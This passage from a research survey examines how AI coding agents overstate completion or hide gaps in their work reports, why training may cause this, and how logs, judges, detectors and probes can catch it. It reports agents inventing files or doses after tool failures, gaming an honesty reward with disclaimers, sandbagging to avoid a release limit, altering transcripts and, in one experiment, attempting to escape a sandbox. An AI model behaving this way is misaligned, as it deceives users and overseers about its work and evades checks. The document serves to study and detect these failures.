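| There is no download tool | Left the failed download unmentioned | 72.0% |
| The file to download does not exist | Left this unmentioned | 60.7% |

In 45.0% of cases where the file did not exist, agents wrote the document themselves, saved it under the requested name and gave no hint that it was synthetic. In one log, an agent searching for a drug dose recorded that it had found none, then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

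The models, all from 2025 or earlier, varied in what they disclosed. GPT-5 always reported that the file did not exist but hid the reading tool's failure in 62.5% of cases.

Many prompts required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, which left no room to say that the file would not open. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models, the rate of undisclosed failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. An explicit instruction not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but 25–50% of the failures remained undisclosed, depending on the model.

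Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that agents report tool failures less reliably when nothing marks the call as failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Nearly all of these fabrications occurred when the tool's output contained no sign of failure. Agents that received an explicit failure signal reported it honestly, and adding one sentence to the prompt about how to report a failure reduced fabrications about tenfold. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents missed 41% of faults that came without an error message, 32 percentage points more than for faults that came with one. In some of these cases, the agent smoothed over the inconsistency in its report to the user.

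The agents in Guo and colleagues' study often hid failures even though their tools returned error messages. Newer models may report failures more honestly, but the studies don't prove this because their tasks and prompts also differed.

An agent can also report in good faith that it has finished when its work is wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even if those tests missed a mistake. They completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% in chains. A request that built on broken code failed about twice as often, and the agents rarely found the earlier mistake. OverclaimBench's definition would not count such a report as an overclaim, because the transcript would show that the agent ran its tests, but the report would affect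 the successor much as an overclaim would.

### False claims in real coding sessions

Laboratory tasks can't show how often developers encounter misreporting. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions shared by developers who agreed to release their logs. They took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions and compared its claims with the record of what the agent had done up to that point. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. The lack of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

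Of the 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. This rate is probably closer to everyday experience than any laboratory figure, but Yang and colleagues describe it as a finding about their sample, not an estimate for the whole collection. Some claims could not be judged faithful or unfaithful, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical.

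Some unfaithful claims do not hide unfinished work. To identify the kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, Yang and colleagues collected 339 other claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
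| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why the audio was silent as an established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new fix live, citing a health check on the old version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. In 110 of the 339 claims, or about a third, the agent said the work was complete although a required part was missing. This subtype of overstated success is the closest match to an unrecorded gap.

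In another 56 claims, agents treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have described the test it ran and added that startup in the real program still needed to be checked, which would have been a gap record.

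These proportions may not hold for the unfaithful claims in the 435 reports. The 339 include only mistakes that a user noticed and the agent conceded, and users are more likely to notice a broken button than a wrong explanation of how the agent fixed it.

After a challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns. The median was three, so a few long disputes pull up the average. The agent's recorded response and working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6, not counting the time users spent reading and checking. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40.3% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.9% in other sessions, although some of that annoyance was surely about the broken software and not the report. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector for such claims.

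### What developers complain about

The 339 claims came from an earlier, larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions, including those in SWE-chat, for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model extracted 16,118 such episodes and sorted them by type. Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.58% of them, behind violations of explicit instructions (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%). In a typical case, the agent said that a feature worked, and the developer replied in the next message that it didn't.

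This is a share of complaints, not sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one, and probably fewer, since some sessions had several. But the count necessarily leaves out false reports that nobody challenged, such as when a developer believes a false claim that the tests passed. These are the most likely to cause trouble later.

Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Yang and colleagues cite this as a sign of a growing problem, but a larger share need not mean more false reports, because complaints of all kinds became less frequent per user message over the same period. Some of the rise may also reflect a change in the mix of agents. Command-line agents have a higher share (26.7%, compared with 20.4% for those built into a code editor) and became more common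 in the later data. Within each group, the share still rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Among episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3% and fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91%. Relying on developers to push back works while they are watching, but no one is there to do it when an agent runs overnight or reports to another agent.

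### Why the rates differ so much

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) also examined SWE-chat. Agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions, about a twentieth of the rate Yang and colleagues found.

The rates differ mostly because the studies use different definitions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, overselling counted as severe only if an LLM judge found that it was flagrant, as when an agent invents test results, or that it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. The paper's judging instructions give the example of an agent that listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't see the page. That counts as overselling, but not as severe, because the user could check the link at a glance. In Yang and colleagues' study, one unsupported claim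 of any importance is enough to count.

| Study | Rate | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Reviews with an untouched file | An overclaim or an omission |
| Guo and colleagues | 54–76% | Tasks with a built-in obstacle | Failing to disclose the obstacle or the switch to another file |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% | Sampled work reports | At least one unfaithful claim of any kind |
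| Tang and colleagues | 22.6% | Episodes in which a developer objected | A complaint about the agent's account of its work |
| Zhang | 1.8% | Sessions | Severe overselling |

One set of sessions could produce nearly the whole range. As an invented example, suppose that a company's agents finish 1,000 sessions, each with one work report. In 400 sessions the agent leaves something undone, and in 300 of those the report hides it. Users notice and complain about 60 of these hidden gaps, and they make 300 complaints in total. Fifteen of the hidden gaps are severe. The company could truthfully say that its agents hide 75% of their gaps, that 30% of reports are misleading, that 20% of complaints concern misreporting, or that 1.5% of sessions contain a severe case.

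The studies also differ in ways that recalculation cannot remove. They tested different models on different work, and only some of the tasks were designed to be hard to report on honestly. OverclaimBench counts omissions, but Yang and colleagues looked for false or unsupported claims, so their method might pass a report that leaves out a skipped file. The setting matters even when the definition is fixed. Zhang applied the same rules to Transluce's own coding sessions and found severe overselling in just 0.1% of them.

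Which figure to use depends on the decision. OverclaimBench gives a developer who has asked for a large review and received a clean report a reason to check which files the agent opened. The 37% is a better guide for a team estimating how much time to spend checking everyday reports. The 1.8% is useful to a company that wants to know how often an agent's false report will end in a serious incident, if its developers work roughly like those in SWE-chat.

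## Why agents overstate completion, and what training has changed

The prompts in Smyth and colleagues' OverclaimBench gave agents no reason to exaggerate. The main explanation for the misleading reports is that training had rewarded the agents for appearing to finish.

### What a grader of final reports rewards

Developers refine models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads only the final report, "I read all 100 files" gets the same score whether the agent opened 100 files or 50, and "I read 50 of the 100 files" probably gets a lower one. The longer and more tedious the task, the more work the agent saves by falsely claiming to have finished it.

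Training often gives one score to a whole attempt, so a high score also reinforces any false sentence the grader failed to check. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They point to a similar problem at OpenAI, which blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

### An illustration: when honesty pays

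Suppose an agent has done part of a task and can either admit this or claim to have finished. Using invented scores, an honest partial report gets 0.4, while a false claim of completion gets 1 if the grader misses it and −1 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches false claims with probability q, a false claim scores (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average. The honest report scores higher only when 0.4 > 1 − 2q, that is, when q > 0.3.

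| Chance of catching a false claim | Average score for a false claim | Score for an honest partial report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

More generally, if an honest partial report scores h and a caught false claim scores −f, honesty scores higher on average when the chance of catching a false claim, q, is greater than (1 − h) / (1 + f). A developer that can't catch more false claims can change the scores instead. Raising only the score for an honest partial report to 0.7 lowers the threshold to 15%, and raising only the penalty to 5 lowers it to 10%. If a caught claim scores zero, the threshold rises to 60%.

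Omissions are harder to catch than overclaims. If the grader catches 40% of overclaims but only 10% of omissions, the average reward is 0.2 for an overclaim, 0.4 for an honest report and 0.8 for an omission. A developer that penalised only false statements might therefore train a model to write "no problems found" without mentioning the files it didn't read.

The model doesn't need to calculate any of this, because training reinforces whichever kind of report scores better. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, observed this in small models. In one version, a model had to say whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward b without any check. Answering "buggy" earned r only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed. On a buggy function, the honest answer was therefore riskier than the false one, the reverse of the example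 above.

If the model's inputs expose the bug with probability p, the model should stay honest when pr is greater than b. In Bottman and Oblomkov's seven set-ups, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs slightly below it also recovered, because the model got better at finding bugs and so earned more for honest answers. When the reward was instead a lottery with the same average at the start, finding bugs better earned nothing extra, and every run below the threshold collapsed into bluffing. In one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the internal activity of a collapsed model, so the model had not lost the ability to tell which answer was right.

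Too large a reward for the honest answer, at three times the break-even level, led two code models to recognise only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A developer that rewards admissions of unfinished work too heavily might similarly get agents that report nonexistent gaps.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The reward explanation assumes that false claims of completion occurred during training and that the grader rewarded them. They may also never have occurred. If every training task was easy enough to finish, a model that learned to do the work and a model that learned to report completion would have behaved identically. They would differ only after release, on tasks long enough to be hard to finish. This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, for which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the well-known example of a game-playing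 agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

A developer could test the two accounts most directly by searching the training logs for high-scoring reports in which the agent claimed work it had not done. The reward explanation predicts many such reports, while goal misgeneralisation predicts almost none. The developer could also retrain the model on the same tasks with a grader that reads the transcripts. This should reduce overclaiming if the old grader had rewarded it. If there were no false claims to catch, the new grader should make little difference, and the developer would need to add longer tasks. Outsiders can't run either test because they have no access to the logs or the training tasks.

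Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

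| Version of o3, without safety training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later model followed its beliefs about the grader much more than the earlier model did. A fixed habit of claiming success would have produced similar rates in both copies. The result supports the idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim at the grader's approval, but it doesn't settle how the model learned to do so. Training may have rewarded dishonesty, or the model may have learned to follow the grader on tasks where the grader rewarded what the developer wanted, which would be a form of misgeneralisation. The experiment also measured broken promises, not false work reports.

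### Greenblatt's argument about apparent success

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, drew on his own experience to make the reward argument in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large tasks that were hard to check. The agents tended to skip the trickier parts, where a failure would not be obvious right away, and then say the task was finished. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

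In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed, since nothing they tested had changed. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks its main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. He attributes it to a collection of habits that did well in training, along with motivated reasoning, rather than to a coherent hidden goal or intentional sabotage. He gave a roughly 70% chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced on work like his, and a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. He expected it to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the result.

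Greenblatt acknowledges that his evidence is one experienced user's impressions of unusually demanding work. In the forum discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company wrote that the essay had persuaded them that such behaviour was more common than they had thought. But they considered it less frightening than the kinds of misalignment that researchers had feared, such as a model that strategically subverts its training, because models that follow bad habits are easier to detect and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but he thought some OpenAI models do reason about how to please their grader.

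Another reply on LessWrong argued that Greenblatt had been too generous, and that everything he described could come from models trying their best to do whatever training would reward. The o3 results, published three months later, fit this view of o3 better than the idea that its behaviors are unconnected habits, but they are little evidence about the Claude models Greenblatt was using.

A third reply suggested that many tasks are only hard to check at first. Nobody can tell whether a strategy memo is sound on the day it's written, but six months later people can check whether its predictions came true. If developers collected these outcomes and used them in training, they could catch more false claims of success. However, the feedback would be slow, and the model may have been replaced by the time it arrives.

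### Training on tasks that cannot be done

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on infeasible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Any claim of success on an infeasible task is false, so the grader can catch every such claim without reading the transcript, which raises q to 1 in the example above.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after introducing this method. In OverclaimBench, they left at least one file untouched in 219 runs. They claimed a complete review in 48.4% of these runs and were misleading, counting omissions, in 93.6%. These results don't show what the misleading rate would have been without the training. It might have been lower, or up to 6.4 percentage points higher. The training may still have helped in ways this rate doesn't measure, for instance by turning some overclaims into omissions. To measure its effect, OpenAI would have to train two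 copies of a model, one with the infeasible tasks and one without, and give both the same reviews.

The lesson may also not carry over to the reviews in OverclaimBench, because those could be completed. A model can learn to admit that a tool is broken without learning to admit that it stopped reading halfway. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 was similarly inconsistent, always reporting a missing file but usually hiding the failure of its reading tool.

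### Confessions

Another approach is to leave the ordinary answer alone and ask for a separate account of it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual graders score the answer.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
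4. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the score for the answer.

The last step makes it safe for the model to confess. If it cheated and the first grader didn't notice, it keeps that reward and can earn another by admitting what it did. In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and labelled them "(12)" and "(18)" anyway, but reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

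Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this figure appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its misbehaviour.

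OpenAI tested whether a model that learns to fool the grader of its answers would also fool the grader of its confessions. The same weak model graded both. The answers increasingly exploited the grader's mistakes, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure to comply.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* with a calculation much like the one above. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, it does better by cheating. In the confession, a lie still works only half the time, but an honest description of the cheat is easy to write and easy to check. As long as the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

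That reasoning works best for deliberate cheating, because a model can't confess to a gap it doesn't know about. Most failures to confess came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

In this January follow-up, Barak and colleagues also compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, the model was considerably more likely to state that its bad behaviour had broken a particular requirement, and less likely to say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model learned that its developer would not release it if it scored above 50%, and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. The trained model often confessed to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these confessions as borderline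 cases, but the missing reason is the most important part for a reader who has to decide what to do next.

Confessions have only been tested at small scale, and OpenAI presents them as a way to detect misbehaviour, not to prevent it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training could in theory make the model worse at its normal work, because it alters the same weights the model uses for that work. Its alternative puts the honest "personality" in an add-on that stays switched off while the model answers.

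In a handoff, a confession helps the successor only if the software requests it and passes it on, because the model writes it separately from the work report and only when asked. The fixed list of requirements should suit file reviews well, since it would include "read all 100 files", but OpenAI did not test this.

### The honesty reward that produced disclaimers

In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, the model repeatedly gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. It also addressed notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the task instructions had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments, and resumed from a version of the model that had not yet learned these behaviours.

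An agent can easily satisfy a grader that rewards frankness in general, because some caveats are true of almost any work. If the agent reviewing the payments program ended every report with "Some files may not have received full attention", it could earn the reward without telling the developer anything about that particular review.

A specific statement, such as "I did not open files 51–100", is useful in training because a grader can check it against the transcript. The grader can give credit for each real gap, deduct points for each listed file that the agent had read, and give no credit for a general disclaimer. Without the deduction, the agent could list all 100 files as possibly unread and get credit for every real gap.

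Greenblatt noticed the same problem in finished work. Some agents' reports had a limitations section that touched on what was missing, but usually without making it clear that the agent had skipped part of the task. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, agents often replied that it was a documented limitation and so did not need fixing.

Anthropic has since tried to repair its training environments more generally. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable graders and broken tasks. It returned these to training only after fixing them. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings and that some flawed environments still get through.

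Anthropic tested the effects of such flaws by training a large model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. The model was strongly motivated to achieve high scores and, in simulations, tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This is good evidence that faulty grading can produce a broad drive for apparent success, although Anthropic's summary does not include how often the model falsely claimed to have finished its work.

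### Developers' own scores

Developers now measure false completion claims themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a "deployment simulation" in which OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automated judge to label the replies. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 for comparison. The simulation predicted that Sol would misrepresent how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

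The improvement is plausible but not firmly established. OpenAI tested many kinds of behaviour with a lenient threshold for statistical significance and didn't correct for the number of tests. Its simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, although comparing two simulations with each other removes some of this error.

A 30% reduction in false claims in ordinary conversations is also compatible with the 93.6% in OverclaimBench. OpenAI measured the rate of false claims across all sampled replies, most of which probably concern short tasks the model can easily finish. The 93.6% covers only incomplete reviews.

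The results for coding agents inside OpenAI were less encouraging. In simulated sessions, Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. These actions include deleting data without approval as well as deceptive reporting, and OpenAI describes most overclaiming as low in severity. But OpenAI also gives a serious example, in which Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it knew this was untrue. The script had been given the expected answer rather than computing it.

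OpenAI also found that a monitor reading only the model's reasoning can miss such claims. On impossible coding tasks, Sol often recognised that its tools were unavailable and planned to say so, but then presented unverified work as complete in its final reply.

Anthropic also scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, according to Smyth and colleagues. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". This may help explain why the Claude models in OverclaimBench disclosed fewer of their remaining gaps when they had to delegate.

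The trend across models is mixed:

| Comparison | Change |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Greenblatt saw far fewer badly incomplete tasks, which he attributed mostly to a larger context window, but more cheating |
| Earlier Claude models to Mythos Preview | The rate of cheating on impossible tasks stayed at around 20%, despite clear instructions not to cheat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | Anthropic reported improvements in many of the behaviours Greenblatt described, according to a reply to his essay, and another user confirmed that the model left less work unfinished |
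| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer misrepresentations of completed work in simulated chats, but more serious misbehaviour of all kinds in simulated coding |

These comparisons use different tasks and definitions, and two of them rely on users' impressions, so they can't be combined into a single trend. OpenAI can't easily extend its own series backwards, because it changed the simulation after publishing its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

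Low scores on newer models may also mean less than they seem to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The AI publication Transformer reported that Apollo had found Astra more aware of being tested, and had concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. A model that has learned to satisfy graders may report its gaps faithfully in a test but omit them in real use.

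## Checking a work report against the record

Developers who can't rely on an agent's work report have to compare it with what the agent did. Ordinary software can compare lists to check the report's claims about which files the agent opened. Claims such as "the refund tests pass" are harder to check, and researchers have tried using language models, simple text statistics and measurements of the agent's internal activity.

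### Comparing lists

Suppose a developer asks an agent to review 40 files. According to the log, the agent read 31 of them, and its report names four of the other nine as unread. To find the gaps that the agent didn't disclose, software takes the list of required files and removes those the agent read and those it admitted leaving out:

undisclosed gaps = required − examined − admitted as missing = 40 − 31 − 4 = 5

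The software should remove the disclosed file names from the list of real gaps rather than just subtract the counts, because counts alone can give the wrong result. If the agent had read one of the four files it listed as unread, it disclosed only three of the nine real gaps. Six would remain undisclosed, but subtracting four from nine would still give five.

An admission of incomplete work has to identify the missing items. *MExAS* (2026) tested whether agents can find every relevant record in a large collection. One agent reported that it had individually reviewed "only 6,150 of 145,478 records". The user learns that 139,328 records remain, but not which ones. Agents running in OpenAI's Codex software rarely made even this kind of admission, noting incomplete coverage in 16 of 200 runs. In 72 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged that its search might be incomplete.

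The comparison also needs a list of required items. For a file review, software can generate the list from the folder. If the task is to get a program ready for release, somebody has to write the list, and the comparison can't find a requirement that nobody thought of. The comparison also misses shallow reading, as did the lenient measure that Smyth and colleagues used.

### What the log has to contain

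The comparison is only as accurate as the log. If the log omits subagents' work, for example, the software will report gaps that don't exist. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' records separately because each company's agent software stores them differently.

The log must include the result of each action as well as the request. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding sessions and found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes that agents requested never succeeded. A log of requests alone would list all 40 as done.

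Logs can be falsified. METR (2026) found that agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. Khan and K S propose a log in which each entry includes a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry invalidates every code after it. The codes don't expose an entry that was false when the software wrote it. Someone who controls the whole file could also recalculate every code, so the developer should keep a copy of the latest code where the agent can't reach it.

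### Asking a language model whether the task succeeded

Developers often give an LLM judge the transcript and ask it whether the agent completed its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this method on two benchmarks.

AppWorld simulates personal apps, such as those for email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, and automatic tests check whether the apps are in the right state. Advani calls a run a false success if the agent records "success" but the tests fail. This happened in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. The figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never recorded "fail", and it leaves out runs that ended without a status. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure isn't a good estimate for current agents.

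Three judges then examined 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. They saw the sequence of calls the agent had made to the apps, and in some versions the task as well. Advani measured their performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure. A perfect judge scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a judge that tends to find the honest failure more suspicious scores below 0.5. The best result was 0.54, from GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37 with the calls alone and 0.27 when it also had the task and a hint about what to look for.

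These scores are weaker evidence against the judges than they appear, because every run in the comparison had failed and the judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task. A judge that correctly answered "no" every time with equal confidence would also have scored 0.5. The 0.54 therefore shows that the judges' answers didn't separate false claims from honest failures, but not that the judges mistook failed tasks for completed ones.

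Advani's results on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, are better evidence because the judges had to tell false successes from real ones. Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts, and some also received the full task specification, which the agents never had. None scored above 0.65, though these judges are no longer current and newer ones may do better.

Two surface signals misled the judges. On τ²-bench, they rated transcripts with confident closing language, such as "your refund has been processed", as more complete by 0.27 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the refund existed. On AppWorld, where agents wrote no closing message, the judges took long and complicated sequences of calls as a sign of success, though many of these sequences only read data without changing anything.

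The judges had difficulty because success depended on the final state of a database they couldn't see. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports the same problem on a related benchmark, where a small open-weight judge scored 0.43. The paper points out that a successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite handover to a human.

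*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends judges that can check the evidence themselves by rereading files, querying databases and repeating critical steps. But access to the evidence may not be enough. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge queried the database and found strong evidence that a data migration had succeeded, but deferred to a claim that an expert had verified the opposite.

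Advani also trained much simpler detectors that count words or short sequences of calls. They scored about 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. When a reviewer could look at only 10% of the τ²-bench runs, the runs picked by the simple detector included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. The detector took about a millisecond per run, while the judge took four seconds. Half of the detector's alarms were false. It also learns the vocabulary of its subject, so a detector trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones, and vice versa. Advani therefore recommends using such detectors to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the database directly when more is at stake.

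### Checking each claim against the transcript

Judges do better when they have the relevant evidence and a narrower question. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct customer-service runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Some faults left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply could not distinguish these runs from the correct ones. When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply. When Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the end of the reply, the judge caught one of the four every time and almost always missed the other three.

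Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector for this neglected part, the agent's own account. It uses GPT-6 Astra and works in four steps:

1. It receives the complete work report and the transcript up to that point, without anything the user said later.
2. It picks out the claims that someone could check.
3. It compares each claim with the transcript. It looks for the kinds of error that Yang and colleagues had found in earlier reports, such as a real test result credited to the wrong version.
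4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with the relevant excerpt and a reason.

The baseline was the same model with the same material and a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues had 419 reports to run both methods on, from the sample in which they had found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports. They could score 2,356 claims from 409 of them. The counts in this table follow from their published percentages:

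| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases caught) into one score. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. FaithDetector had an F1 of 97.21% on faithful claims, which are more common and easier to classify, and 88.91% on the unfaithful claims that a developer wants to find.

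In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll". FaithDetector detected that the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button, while the baseline found nothing clearly wrong. FaithDetector can also be too strict. When an agent reported that a standard installation command had created a file, FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

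FaithDetector's 93% can't be compared with the judges' 0.54 because the two numbers are on different scales, FaithDetector uses a much newer model, and the tasks differ. Advani's judges had to infer whether the work had succeeded, which often depended on something outside the transcript, while FaithDetector only has to decide whether the transcript supports a sentence. If an agent writes "all tests pass" and the log contains the passing tests, the claim is faithful even if the tests missed a serious bug.

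FaithDetector also isn't designed to find omissions, since it checks only the claims in the report. The list comparison finds unread files but can't show whether a test result belongs to the right version, so a developer would benefit from using both.

Yang and colleagues wrote both the detector and the annotations used to evaluate it, and they acknowledge that the two may share errors. They also didn't test how much of the improvement came from their list of error types and how much from asking for a verdict on each claim. They warn against using such a detector carelessly in training, since an agent might learn to write claims that evade it.

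### Linking claims to evidence

A reviewer who wants to check a claim first has to find the relevant part of a transcript that may be thousands of lines long. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that turns the transcript into a graph, in which points representing actions, files, test results and claims are joined by labelled links. A link might show that a command produced a table, that a test checked a code change, or that a result supports a claim. The reviewer starts at a claim in the final report and follows the links back to the original log entries.

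In one demonstration, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed that it had not handled missing locations properly, fixed this, added a test and ran the tests again. Its final status mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed the two runs separately, so a reviewer could see which behaviour each had covered.

Software copies the log entries mechanically and marks any it doesn't recognise rather than dropping them. An AI agent adds the links, and Kim and colleagues warn that these may be incomplete or wrong. A claim with no supporting link may therefore lack evidence, or the tool may have missed the evidence. Kim and colleagues keep the original log available so that the reviewer can check.

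They present two case studies and no accuracy figures, and they didn't measure whether reviewers catch more errors with the graph or work faster.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The methods so far examine text that the agent read or wrote. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from its input at each step before it produces any words. The paper tests whether these numbers can be used to detect when an agent is about to report an unfinished task as complete.

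Xu and colleagues ran three small open-weight models on tasks from Guo and colleagues that had built-in obstacles, and on similar tasks that the models could complete. People labelled the final reports as faithful or unfaithful. Xu and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple formula that converts the models' internal numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The formula uses the numbers from the first step, the last step and a weighted average of the two or three steps before the last.

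The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model. The best LLM judge, which saw some or all of the transcript, reached 0.83 to 0.84. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, so a current model might match the probe. The probe may also be partly detecting the obstacle itself, because every completed task without an obstacle counted as faithful.

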